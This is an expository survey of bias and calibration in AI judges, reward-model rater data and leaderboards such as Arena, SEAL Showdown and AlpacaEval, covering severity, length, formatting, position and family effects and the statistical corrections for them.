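The largest audit of this kind covers the twelve AI judges whose severity differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on Brazilian school essays. The results may not carry over exactly from student essays to ratings of AI answers. Sunkavalli also tested eleven of the judges on four sets of English essays, where the harshest and mildest judges differed by 15% to 33% of the score range. Two trained people who marked the same essays differed by about 1% on average. Comparing the extremes of eleven judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of the judges' severity was still 8 to 15 times that implied by the human pair.

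A new version of a judge can be much more severe or lenient than the old one. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and in all five the severity differed by more than chance would explain. The smallest shift was 19 points out of 1,000, and the largest was 133, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring the same essays lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who upgrades the judge halfway through an evaluation could therefore mistake a harsher judge for worse answers.

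Halo is the tendency of a general impression to affect separate scores, for instance when an attractive layout raises the score for accuracy. When Sunkavalli compared AI judges with two trained people on the same essays and traits, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone person. A first comparison had suggested that the AI judges showed more halo than trained people, and he considers the question open. Scoring each criterion in a separate request reduced the median halo of six inexpensive judges from 0.31 to 0.16.

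Researchers can use human-scored essays to correct the judges' severity. Sunkavalli subtracted each judge's average error on 100 human-scored essays, which reduced the typical error on essays held back for testing from 191 points to 160. Also stretching or compressing each judge's scale reduced it to 154. The remaining error comes partly from mistakes in the human scores and partly from disagreements about particular essays, which no adjustment of the scale can remove.

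Sunkavalli also divided up the variance in the Brazilian scores:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Severity of the judge | 16.7% |
| Particular judges disagreeing about particular essays | 14.3% |
| The same judge scoring the same essay again | 7.8% |
| Differences between topics, and judges reacting differently to topics | 4.5% |

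When one judge compares two essays, the judge's severity cancels, which removes the 16.7% but leaves the 14.3%. The 14.3% includes any differences in how much the judges like long essays. A liking for long essays that all twelve judges share equally is counted in the 56.7%, where it looks like a real difference between the essays.

### A slope and an offset for each person

The human ratings behind reward models contain similar differences. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for them in PRISM, whose participants rated answers on a 100-point scale. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It starts with one reward model trained on everyone's preferences, then describes rater $i$'s rating of answer $j$ as

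$$s_{ij} = a_i\, r_j + b_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward score. The slope $a_i$ is the number of rating points per unit of reward, and the offset $b_i$ is the rating this person would give an answer with a reward of zero. A lenient rater has a high offset, and a rater who uses only a narrow part of the scale has a small slope.

Some people in PRISM gave only six ratings, too few to estimate a slope and an offset reliably. PEBS therefore moves each person's estimates toward the average of all raters, a step known as shrinkage. For the offset,

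$$b_i^{\text{shrunk}} = w_i\, b_i + (1-w_i)\,\bar b, \qquad w_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_i}$$

where $\tau^2$ is how much true offsets vary between people and $V_i$ is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. The slope has its own version of the same formula.

Suppose offsets average 60 and vary between people with a variance of 100, and a single rating has a noise variance of 540. One person's ratings give an estimated offset of 80. If this estimate comes from six ratings, $V_i$ is $540/6 = 90$, the weight is 0.53 and the shrunk offset is 70.5. If it comes from 60 ratings, $V_i$ is 9, the weight is 0.92 and the shrunk offset is 78.3.

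Raj used these methods to predict ratings that he had held back from 1,394 people:

| Method | Typical error, in rating points |
|---|---|
| No correction | 27.13 |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate slope and offset for each person | 23.73 |
| Separate slope and offset with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with a single slope and offset, but Raj found that it didn't change how often the predictions ranked a person's preferred answer above the other one. That accuracy was 0.6834 with or without PEBS.

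Raj proves that the accuracy has to stay the same if every slope is positive. Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1. For a person with a slope of 10 and an offset of 30, the predicted ratings are 50 and 40. For someone with a slope of 4 and an offset of 60, they are 68 and 64. The first answer gets the higher rating in both cases because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the order. One person in PRISM had a slightly negative slope after shrinkage, but this did not change the measured accuracy.

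Most of the improvement comes from the offsets. Shrunk offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and shrunk slopes alone by 0.74%. The offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they no longer matched the answers. Knowing that someone usually gives ratings in the 80s helps to predict their next rating, whatever the answer says. It does not help to predict a choice between two answers, because the offset cancels:

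$$(a_i r_A + b_i) - (a_i r_B + b_i) = a_i (r_A - r_B)$$

The slope remains and affects how confidently the model predicts the choice. The Bradley-Terry loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, fell by 5.7% on average but barely changed for the median pair. Raj attributes this gain to a minority of people with unusual offsets. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the equation, in which only the slope is left.

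The slope also reflects how closely a person's ratings track the reward scores, as well as how much of the scale they use. When a line is fitted to one person's ratings, its slope equals the correlation between the ratings and the reward scores, multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. If the reward scores have a standard deviation of 1, someone whose ratings have a standard deviation of 10 and correlate at 0.8 with the reward has a slope of 8. So does someone whose ratings have a standard deviation of 32 and correlate at 0.25. The first person uses a narrow part of the scale, while the second uses a wide part and has unusual tastes. Raj finds that differences in what people value explain more of the variation in slopes than rating noise does, so correcting for slope may treat some differences of opinion as differences in scale use.

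The method also works for other ratings, with limits. It reduced the error by 9.66% on PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, with reward models trained to predict coherence, it made predictions much worse for two of the four underlying language models. Shrinkage needs about five ratings per person before it beats a single slope and offset, and Raj reports that it makes predictions worse for 28.1% of people.

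Two of Raj's results seem to show more than better predictions of ratings. In a short training test, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the policy had moved some distance from its starting point, but the corrected reward did not. A change in the reward's scale could explain this difference, even if the reward still favors the same answers. The optimal policy depends on the reward only through $r/\beta$, so halving the reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

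Raj also relabeled preference pairs with the corrected reward and trained new policies on them, which raised accuracy on held-out pairs by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. But the correction doesn't change which of two answers scores higher when the same person rated both, so the improvement probably comes from replacing people's choices with the reward model's labels, or from pairs whose answers had different raters.

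### Why rescaling cannot remove a shared taste

Correcting for how widely each person spreads their ratings can change which answer has the higher average when people disagree. Suppose a developer averages ratings from three people. Two rate answer A 5 points above answer B, and the third rates B 30 points above A, so B has the higher average. If the third person's gap is larger only because they spread their ratings six times as widely as the others, correcting for this reduces the gap to 5 points, and A has the higher average.

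Now suppose that B is longer than A and that everyone rates it higher for this reason. A correction multiplies each person's ratings by some positive number $c_i$ and adds a constant. The average lead of B over A becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,(y_{iB} - y_{iA})$$

Every term in the sum is positive, so B still wins whatever the slopes and offsets are, even if A is the better answer.

Adding more raters with the same taste doesn't help either, because averaging removes independent errors but leaves shared ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point about annotators who work under stress. The paper has no data on whether stress changes preferences, but the statistical argument holds for any influence that pushes most raters in the same direction.

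Some methods deliberately keep the original ranking. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), an AI judge compares documents in a tournament for each search query. An item response model then sets the scale and offset of each query's scores so that scores are comparable across queries. This doesn't change the order within each query, so any effect of length on that order remains.

### A model with terms for length, position and family

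Removing a taste for length requires a term for length itself. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, add one to the Bradley-Terry model, along with terms for two other possible biases. They fit it to data from MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 judges the conversations of other language models. With the terms written out, the log-odds that model A's answer beats model B's are

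$$\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma + u_j + \beta\,\ell_{AB} + \lambda_{Aj} - \lambda_{Bj}$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's ability, $\gamma$ is the average advantage of being listed first, and $u_j$ adjusts that advantage for judge $j$. The coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the standardized difference in length, and $\lambda$ is the judge's favoritism toward models from its own family.

MT-Bench also includes scores for single answers. Katoch and colleagues describe these with a many-facet Rasch model that uses the same abilities. They call the overall model a hybrid because they fit both parts together, with equal weight. Severity appears only in the part for single scores.

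The last column below converts each estimate into the chance of winning against an equally able model when nothing else differs.

| Advantage | Estimate | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Being listed first | −0.165 | 46% |
| One standard deviation more length | +0.163 | 54% |
| Belonging to the judge's family | +0.411 | 60% |

The 95% interval for length runs from 0.058 to 0.268, or from a 51% to a 57% chance of winning. The printed interval for position runs from −0.253 to +0.076, which would include zero. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because the estimate, −0.165, lies almost exactly halfway between −0.253 and −0.076. There is no interval for the family effect.

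The test did not balance the order of answers, so position affected some models more than others. The judge's preference for the second answer helped claude-v1, which appeared second far more often than first, and hurt llama-13b, which appeared first far more often. After the correction, about one pair of models in ten changed order (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.80). Katoch and colleagues also simulated 30 models, and the hybrid usually needed fewer comparisons than simple averages to recover the true ranking.

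The length coefficient is harder to interpret as a bias. Katoch and colleagues say it shows a preference for longer answers irrespective of their quality, but their model has only one ability parameter for each language model and no measure of the quality of individual answers. Suppose a language model sometimes solves a problem fully in 300 words and sometimes gives up after 50. A judge with no length bias would prefer the 300-word answers, and the estimate of $\beta$ would still be positive. Rankings that adjust votes for length with a similar coefficient have the same problem.

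The family effect should also be interpreted with caution. If GPT-4 made every comparison, a GPT model's ability and GPT-4's favoritism toward it would always appear as the sum $\theta_A + \lambda_A$, and only a penalty on large values or outside data could separate them. Adding judges from other families would solve this. Katoch and colleagues also report that the correction moved "provider-affiliated" models up the most, which is puzzling because removing favoritism toward a model should move it down.

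### Ratings without a stable preference

All these models assume that a rating reflects something the rater perceives in the text, plus the rater's habits and random noise. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that a preference is always there. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, that the same person had rated. In 136 of these pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

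The researchers examined 44 cases in which the prompt and the answer were identical both times. They judged that in 25 of these (57%) the text gave people no basis for a stable preference. The 44 cases were selected because the ratings disagreed, so the 57% doesn't estimate how common such ratings are in the whole dataset. In another 14 cases, the person could reasonably have judged the answer in different ways. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because the neutrality seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

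Wording also affected the ratings in PluriHarms. When two requests had the same meaning, their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In the most extreme case, one person rated the harm of a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a rephrased version at 0.

Rater models treat this inconsistency as noise, which would be harmless if it averaged out. But in PluriHarms, the people with more inconsistent ratings also rated content as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. A Rasch model would describe these people as severe, in the sense of giving low scores, and shift their ratings upward. If they really consider the content harmless, this would remove a difference of opinion. If they have no opinion, there is nothing for the correction to recover. (Part of the correlation may be mechanical, since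 someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.)

### How language models fill in questionnaires

Researchers have also tested language models with the questionnaires that psychologists use to detect response styles in people. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 language models a personality inventory in which about half the statements are reversed. Let $F$ be a respondent's average on the forward statements and $R$ the average on the reversed ones, on a five-point scale and without flipping any scores. Then

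$$\text{trait} = 3 + \frac{F-R}{2}, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{F+R}{2} - 3$$

A person who averages 4 on forward statements and 2 on reversed ones has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A language model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1.

Bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between language models, depending on the trait, and for 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Five of the models gave every statement the same number. The bias was smaller in the most capable models but did not disappear. Some models leaned toward the low end of the scale and others toward the high end, so the bias isn't simply acquiescence.

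*Probable but Not Valid* tested 47 language models that filled in an employee survey as if they were particular people. The median model was slightly more acquiescent than humans, by 0.21 of a human standard deviation. This is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' findings, because biases in opposite directions partly cancel in a median. The models' tendency to avoid the end points was much stronger. The median model chose an end point 3% of the time, compared with 27% for humans, and the midpoint 38%, compared with 21%.

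The study also covered fourteen "decision models", which return a probability for each category instead of text. Several seemed to agree with everything, but this was mostly because they misread negative statements. One averaged 3.86 out of 5 on "I usually resist new ideas", while humans averaged 1.86.

Survey researchers already have models for respondents who avoid end points, and these could be used if AI judges do the same. *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) describes response styles as a major topic in work on tree models. But a search of preprints for this topic found no tree model or nominal response model fitted to the ratings that train reward models.

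The nearest work uses the graded response model, which gives each rater thresholds for reaching each score but has no separate dimension for extremity. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses a version of it to measure how far language models shift their questionnaire responses toward what looks socially desirable. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to AI judges. They make small changes to a judge's prompt, such as a typo or an extra line break, and estimate how the judge uses the scale under each version:

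$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

The quality $\theta_j$ of text $j$ is the same for all versions of the prompt, but the thresholds $\beta_{pk}$ and the sharpness $\alpha_p$ (how strongly the scores depend on quality) can vary. If they do, a trivial edit to the prompt has changed how the judge uses the scale.

Choi and colleagues considered the nominal response model but rejected it because it treats the categories as unordered. The general form does, but the version that survey researchers use for response styles keeps the categories in order by fixing the trait weights. There is no obvious obstacle to fitting this version to an AI judge's scores, and it could show whether two judges disagree about an answer or only about when to give full marks.

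### Balanced keying for a reward model

Mapping (b) treats the reward model as the respondent and its sensitivity to a surface feature as the habit. A researcher can then measure a shared taste by reversing the relation between style and correctness, just as questionnaire designers reverse statements. The method below is a suggestion by analogy with the formulas of Meyer and colleagues, and its numbers are made up.

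For each question, take a right and a wrong answer and write both in plain text and with formatting. In a forward pair, the right answer has the formatting. In a reversed pair, the wrong answer has it. Subtract the reward for the wrong answer from the reward for the right one:

$$F = r(\text{right, formatted}) - r(\text{wrong, plain}) = c + s$$

$$R = r(\text{right, plain}) - r(\text{wrong, formatted}) = c - s$$

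Here $c$ is the average effect of being right and $s$ is the average effect of formatting, so

$$c = \frac{F+R}{2}, \qquad s = \frac{F-R}{2}$$

Correctness counts in the same direction in both pairs, but formatting counts in opposite directions. The sum therefore gives the substance and the difference gives the style, the reverse of the questionnaire formulas.

| Question | Forward gap $F$ | Reversed gap $R$ | Correctness $c$ | Formatting $s$ |
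|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| **Average** | **1.73** | **0.53** | **1.13** | **0.60** |

On average, formatting raises the reward about half as much as correctness does. On question 1 it raises the reward more than correctness does, so the formatted wrong answer scores higher than the plain right one. Subtracting 0.60 from the reward of every formatted answer would change the right answer's margin over the wrong one from −0.5 to 0.1, putting it ahead. Correcting for each rater's slope and offset cannot do this, because it adjusts for how the rater uses the scale and leaves the effect of formatting in place.

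A test with only forward pairs would be like a questionnaire without reversed statements. On such a test, a reward model with $c = 1.5$ and $s = 0.2$ and one with $c = 0.2$ and $s = 1.5$ would both have an average gap of 1.7. Reversed pairs separate them, with average gaps of 1.3 and −1.3. RM-Bench contains both kinds of pairs, but it reports how often the right answer scores higher, not the size of the gap.

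The four scores for a question also show whether formatting helps right and wrong answers equally. On question 1, suppose the right answer scores 5.0 with formatting and 3.0 without, and the wrong answer scores 3.5 with formatting and 2.5 without. Formatting then adds 2.0 to the right answer and 1.0 to the wrong one, and the estimate of 1.5 is the average of the two. Subtracting 1.5 from the score of every formatted answer would correct too little for the right answer and too much for the wrong one.

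This test needs only one reward model. Researchers using a questionnaire have to compare many people because they don't know anyone's true traits, but here the researcher knows which answer is right from a worked solution or a unit test. Even if every reward model favored formatting equally, each would still show the same positive $s$.

Testing several reward models would also show how they differ. If $c$ and $s$ are unrelated across models, the covariance between their forward and reversed gaps is $\sigma_c^2 - \sigma_s^2$, where $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the variances of $c$ and $s$ between models. A negative covariance would mean that the models differ more in how much formatting affects their scores than in how much correctness does.

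As in other rewriting experiments, formatting an answer may also change its content, which would affect $s$. A reward model that can't recognize right answers in a subject will have a $c$ near zero, just as a language model that misreads a questionnaire's reversed statements seems to have no trait. When $c$ is near zero, even a small $s$ will decide most comparisons, so the size of $s$ is meaningful only relative to $c$. A positive $s$ is an error only if correctness is the target. If the target is the asker's satisfaction, a researcher would need ratings from readers to decide how much credit formatting deserves.

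## Style-controlled ratings in public rankings

The balanced test just described needs questions with known right answers, which public rankings of language models mostly lack. On Arena, the best known of these rankings, people type whatever question they like, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Nobody checks which answer was right. Arena therefore handles style statistically, by estimating how much length and formatting affect the votes and taking that effect out of each model's score. (The site began as Chatbot Arena, a project of the Berkeley research group LMSYS, and became a company called LMArena in 2025. It now goes by Arena.)

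### Adding style to the regression

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control in August 2024. Arena's ordinary ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry model with one score $\beta$ for each language model. Style control adds four terms, for an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of Markdown headers, lists and bold passages. The log-odds that model A's answer beats model B's become

$$\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k, \qquad z_k = \operatorname{normalize}\!\left(\frac{f_{kA}-f_{kB}}{f_{kA}+f_{kB}}\right)$$

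Here $f_{kA}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in A's answer. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. Normalizing then puts the four features in units of one standard deviation, which makes them comparable.

A single logistic regression estimates the model scores $\beta$ and the style coefficients $\gamma_k$ together. Arena then ranks the models by $\beta$ alone, as if their answers had the same length and formatting.

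LMSYS published these coefficients for the 2024 votes:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With all four features in the regression, one standard deviation of extra length raises the chance of beating an equally good model from 50% to 56%, while one standard deviation of extra lists raises it to less than 51%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was more than three times as large. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the list coefficient had included part of the effect of length. Any unmeasured feature can distort the coefficients of the features it correlates with in the same way.

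### Two equal models, one of them wordier

Suppose models A and B have the same score $\beta$ and use no Markdown, but A typically writes 600 tokens where B writes 300. Suppose also that this relative difference of 0.33 is one standard deviation. A then wins 56% of the votes, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would put A ahead by 0.249. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French voting site, describes the usual convention for ratings like Arena's, in which 400 points correspond to tenfold odds. On that scale, A leads by 43 points. With style control, the length term accounts for the whole lead and the two models tie.

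The regression can separate length from ability only because the gap in length varies between comparisons. Sometimes Model A writes 1,500 tokens and Model B writes 300, and sometimes both write the same amount. If A wins 62% of the votes when its response is much longer and 50% when the lengths match, the difference must come from length or from something that varies with it.

### What moved in 2024

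Style control changed the ranking considerably. The table below shows six models' places in the overall ranking before and after each adjustment. Models with overlapping margins of error share a place.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
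| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini and GPT-4o-mini, two small, inexpensive models that had tied with much larger ones, both fell in the style-controlled rankings. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

Claude 3 Opus gained much more from the Markdown adjustment than from the length adjustment, even though length has by far the largest coefficient. A model's score changes by the coefficient times how much its style differs from its rivals', so a small coefficient can matter to a model with an unusual style. The Markdown-only adjustment probably raised Opus too much, because the coefficient for list count included part of the effect of length. Opus dropped back from 8th to 10th once length had its own term.

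### Emoji and tone

By 2025 many models had become more enthusiastic. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) added the number of emoji to the regression and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each model's side of a conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. Length still had the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The tone coefficients ranged from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, and the emoji coefficient was practically zero (−0.004). With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

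The effect looks much stronger in the raw votes. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but these percentages aren't adjusted for which models wrote the answers or how long they were. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Arena attributes this to users who ask for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me".

Tone is also hard to separate from quality. LMArena illustrates negative tone with an answer to a riddle about a girl called Sally, who has three brothers, each with two sisters. The answer begins by telling the user there was no need to specify that Sally is a girl, then concludes that she has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter could reject that answer for its rudeness or its wrong arithmetic, and the regression would count the vote against the tone in either case. LMArena cautions that positive answers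 may simply be better.

### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's release of Llama 4 the same month showed how much a developer could gain by tuning a model for these votes. Meta promoted the model's Arena result, but the version on Arena was not the one the public could download. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the Arena version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, and users soon noticed that the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled answers.

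In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena called the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, promised to add the public version to the ranking and tightened its policies. Neowin reported that the public version later ranked below rivals that were already months old.

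Style control lowered the experimental version only from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder. If the two versions differed only in presentation, the four features that style control measures left out much of what won the votes. But Meta may also have changed the substance of the answers, and we can't tell from the rankings how much of the gap between the versions came from presentation and how much from substance.

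As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a developer who wants a score for a model before its release to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. Arena removes the score if the released model differs. Developers may still test several unreleased variants anonymously and see the results privately. A developer who then releases the variant with the most votes is in effect doing best-of-N sampling, with voters in place of a reward model. Style control reduces the advantage a variant can gain from length or Markdown, but it does not adjust for charm.

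### How Arena treats style now

Arena first offered style control as an optional view. *RSI Arena* (2026), a separate project that collects its own votes and uses the same four features, reports that style control has been Arena's default since May 2025. Arena still publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control, according to its description of the leaderboard data.

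The search ranking is an exception to the default. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that style affected votes differently when models answered from web searches. It therefore returned to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model as the default for search while it studied the difference.

In May 2026 Arena added two more terms to several rankings. It had begun turning some one-model chats into comparisons partway through, and the votes from these comparisons favored the model on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier answers.

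Correcting for position is safer than correcting for length. If Arena assigns the sides at random, the answers on the left are no better on average than those on the right, so any advantage they have is a bias. It is less clear that the advantage for models from the same company is a bias. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (2025) reported that Gemini models did better in continued conversations when the preceding answer also came from a Gemini model. They may be better at continuing from a related model's answer, in which case the new term removes some real quality from their ratings.

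### SEAL Showdown and the appeal of waiting

Scale AI runs a similar ranking in its chat application. The application occasionally shows users a second model's answer alongside the answer from the model they are using and asks which they prefer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a Bradley-Terry model with terms for length, Markdown, loading time and whether a model was already in the conversation.

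Length mattered a great deal in the raw votes. An answer that was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. The adjustments moved several models:

| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
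| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most when Scale AI controlled for length. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text instead of Markdown, so controlling for Markdown helped it.

The coefficient for loading time is the surprising one, because people preferred slower answers. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but warns that an unmeasured factor could explain the result. An unmeasured factor seems at least as likely, because models that reason before answering take longer and give better answers on difficult prompts. In Scale AI's comparisons of Claude models with and without extended thinking, thinking helped mainly on the harder prompts, which fits this explanation. If it is right, correcting for loading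 time would penalize models for the reasoning that improved their answers.

Scale AI's comparisons of Claude models with and without extended thinking fit this account, since thinking helped mainly on the harder prompts. If that account is right, correcting for loading time would penalize models for the thinking that improved their answers.

Loading time also overlaps with length, because long answers take longer to generate. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from 2nd to 7th when Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, but only to 3rd when it used all three controls.

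### What a length coefficient contains

A positive coefficient for length can reflect the quality of longer answers as well as a preference for length. A positive coefficient for loading time can be just as confounded, but it is easier to recognize as suspicious because few people enjoy waiting. LMSYS acknowledged the problem with length when it introduced style control, writing that its analysis was "still observational" and that longer answers might also be better ones. Its example was a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

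In a simplified form, the estimated coefficient is

$$\gamma \approx \tau + \kappa + \delta\rho$$

Here $\tau$ is the voters' taste for length itself, and $\kappa$ is the extra quality that comes with one unit of length. Voters also like some unmeasured feature, such as flattery, with strength $\delta$, and each unit of length comes with $\rho$ units of that feature. The regression estimates only the total, $\tau + \kappa + \delta\rho$. If $\tau$, $\kappa$ and $\delta$ are each 0.10 and $\rho$ is 0.5, the total is 0.25, close to what LMSYS found.

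Using these invented numbers, suppose a thorough model writes one unit more than its rivals and never flatters. Its length adds an undeserved 0.10, or 17 rating points. Style control subtracts 0.25, or 43 points, which leaves the model 26 points too low. Of those 26 points, 17 are lost credit for useful content, and 9 are a deduction for flattery found in other long answers but not in this model's.

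A model that writes answers of average length but flatters users by two units more than its rivals would gain 35 points from the flattery, and controlling for length would remove none of them. The same correction can therefore remove points that one model earned on merit and leave bias in another model's rating.

Collecting more votes would not separate these parts. Adding a term for flattery would help with $\delta\rho$, if flattery were measured, but $\kappa$ would remain. The hybrid model fitted to MT-Bench in the previous section has the same weakness.

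LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials. Formatting would be the easiest feature to test this way, because a site could show the same answer with its Markdown rendered for some voters and as plain text for others. Since the words would be identical, any difference in votes would come from the formatting. Length can't be isolated in the same way, because shortening an answer means removing some of its words.

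### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

An automated ranking makes experiments easier because an AI judge can score as many versions of an answer as researchers produce. In AlpacaEval, each model responds to the same 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's score is the average probability that the judge prefers its response.

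Developers soon found that long answers scored well. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the score would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They described the log-odds that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{length}_m - \text{length}_b}{\text{standard deviation}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x$$

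The $\theta$ terms describe overall ability, $d_x$ is the instruction's difficulty for the baseline, and $\psi$ allows models to react differently to difficulty. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. It equals 0.76 at one standard deviation and 0.96 at two, and never exceeds 1.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, predict the model's chance of winning on each instruction, and average the results. Suppose a model's ability term is −0.4 and its long answers add 0.6. If we leave out the instruction term, its raw win rate is 55% and its length-controlled win rate is 40%. The baseline still scores exactly 50% against itself, so the corrected numbers can still be read as win rates.

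To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models either to be concise or to answer "with as much detail as possible". The win rates below are percentages.

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
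| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

Asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail raised its raw score by 14.3 points but its controlled score by only 1.6. For Claude 2.1, the gain shrank less, from 8.7 points to 5.0. This is better evidence than a regression on votes alone, because the researchers changed the length deliberately. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, since a request for detail should also produce more content. Claude's remaining 5 points could be leftover bias or a real improvement.

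The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena had no style control at the time, so its rankings reflected voters' own preference for long answers. The higher correlation suggests that the AI judge had favored length more than people did. It doesn't show that the corrected score is free of length bias, because a score without that bias might match Arena's rankings less closely.

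Dubois and colleagues also showed how a developer could exploit the correction. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. A simple version of the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at normal length, which raised its win rate to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of $\phi_m$, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before it attributes them to length, reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. Ordinary models produce a milder form of the same pattern when they respond to hard questions with short, bad answers.

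Dubois and colleagues list comparing models at equal length as a simplifying assumption. This comparison suits a developer who can ask for shorter answers and wants to know which model is better apart from length. Someone who will use the models without adjusting their output may learn more from the raw score, because the extra length is part of what they will get.

### One coefficient for everyone

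AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, whereas Arena's formula applies one length coefficient to every model and voter in a ranking. Suppose half the voters have a length coefficient of 0.5 and the other half have none. The regression will estimate roughly 0.25. If a model writes one unit more than its rivals, the correction subtracts 43 points from its rating, which is only half of its length advantage with the first group and an unwarranted penalty for the second, where length gave it no advantage. The errors roughly cancel in the overall ranking, but neither group gets a ranking that fits its preferences.

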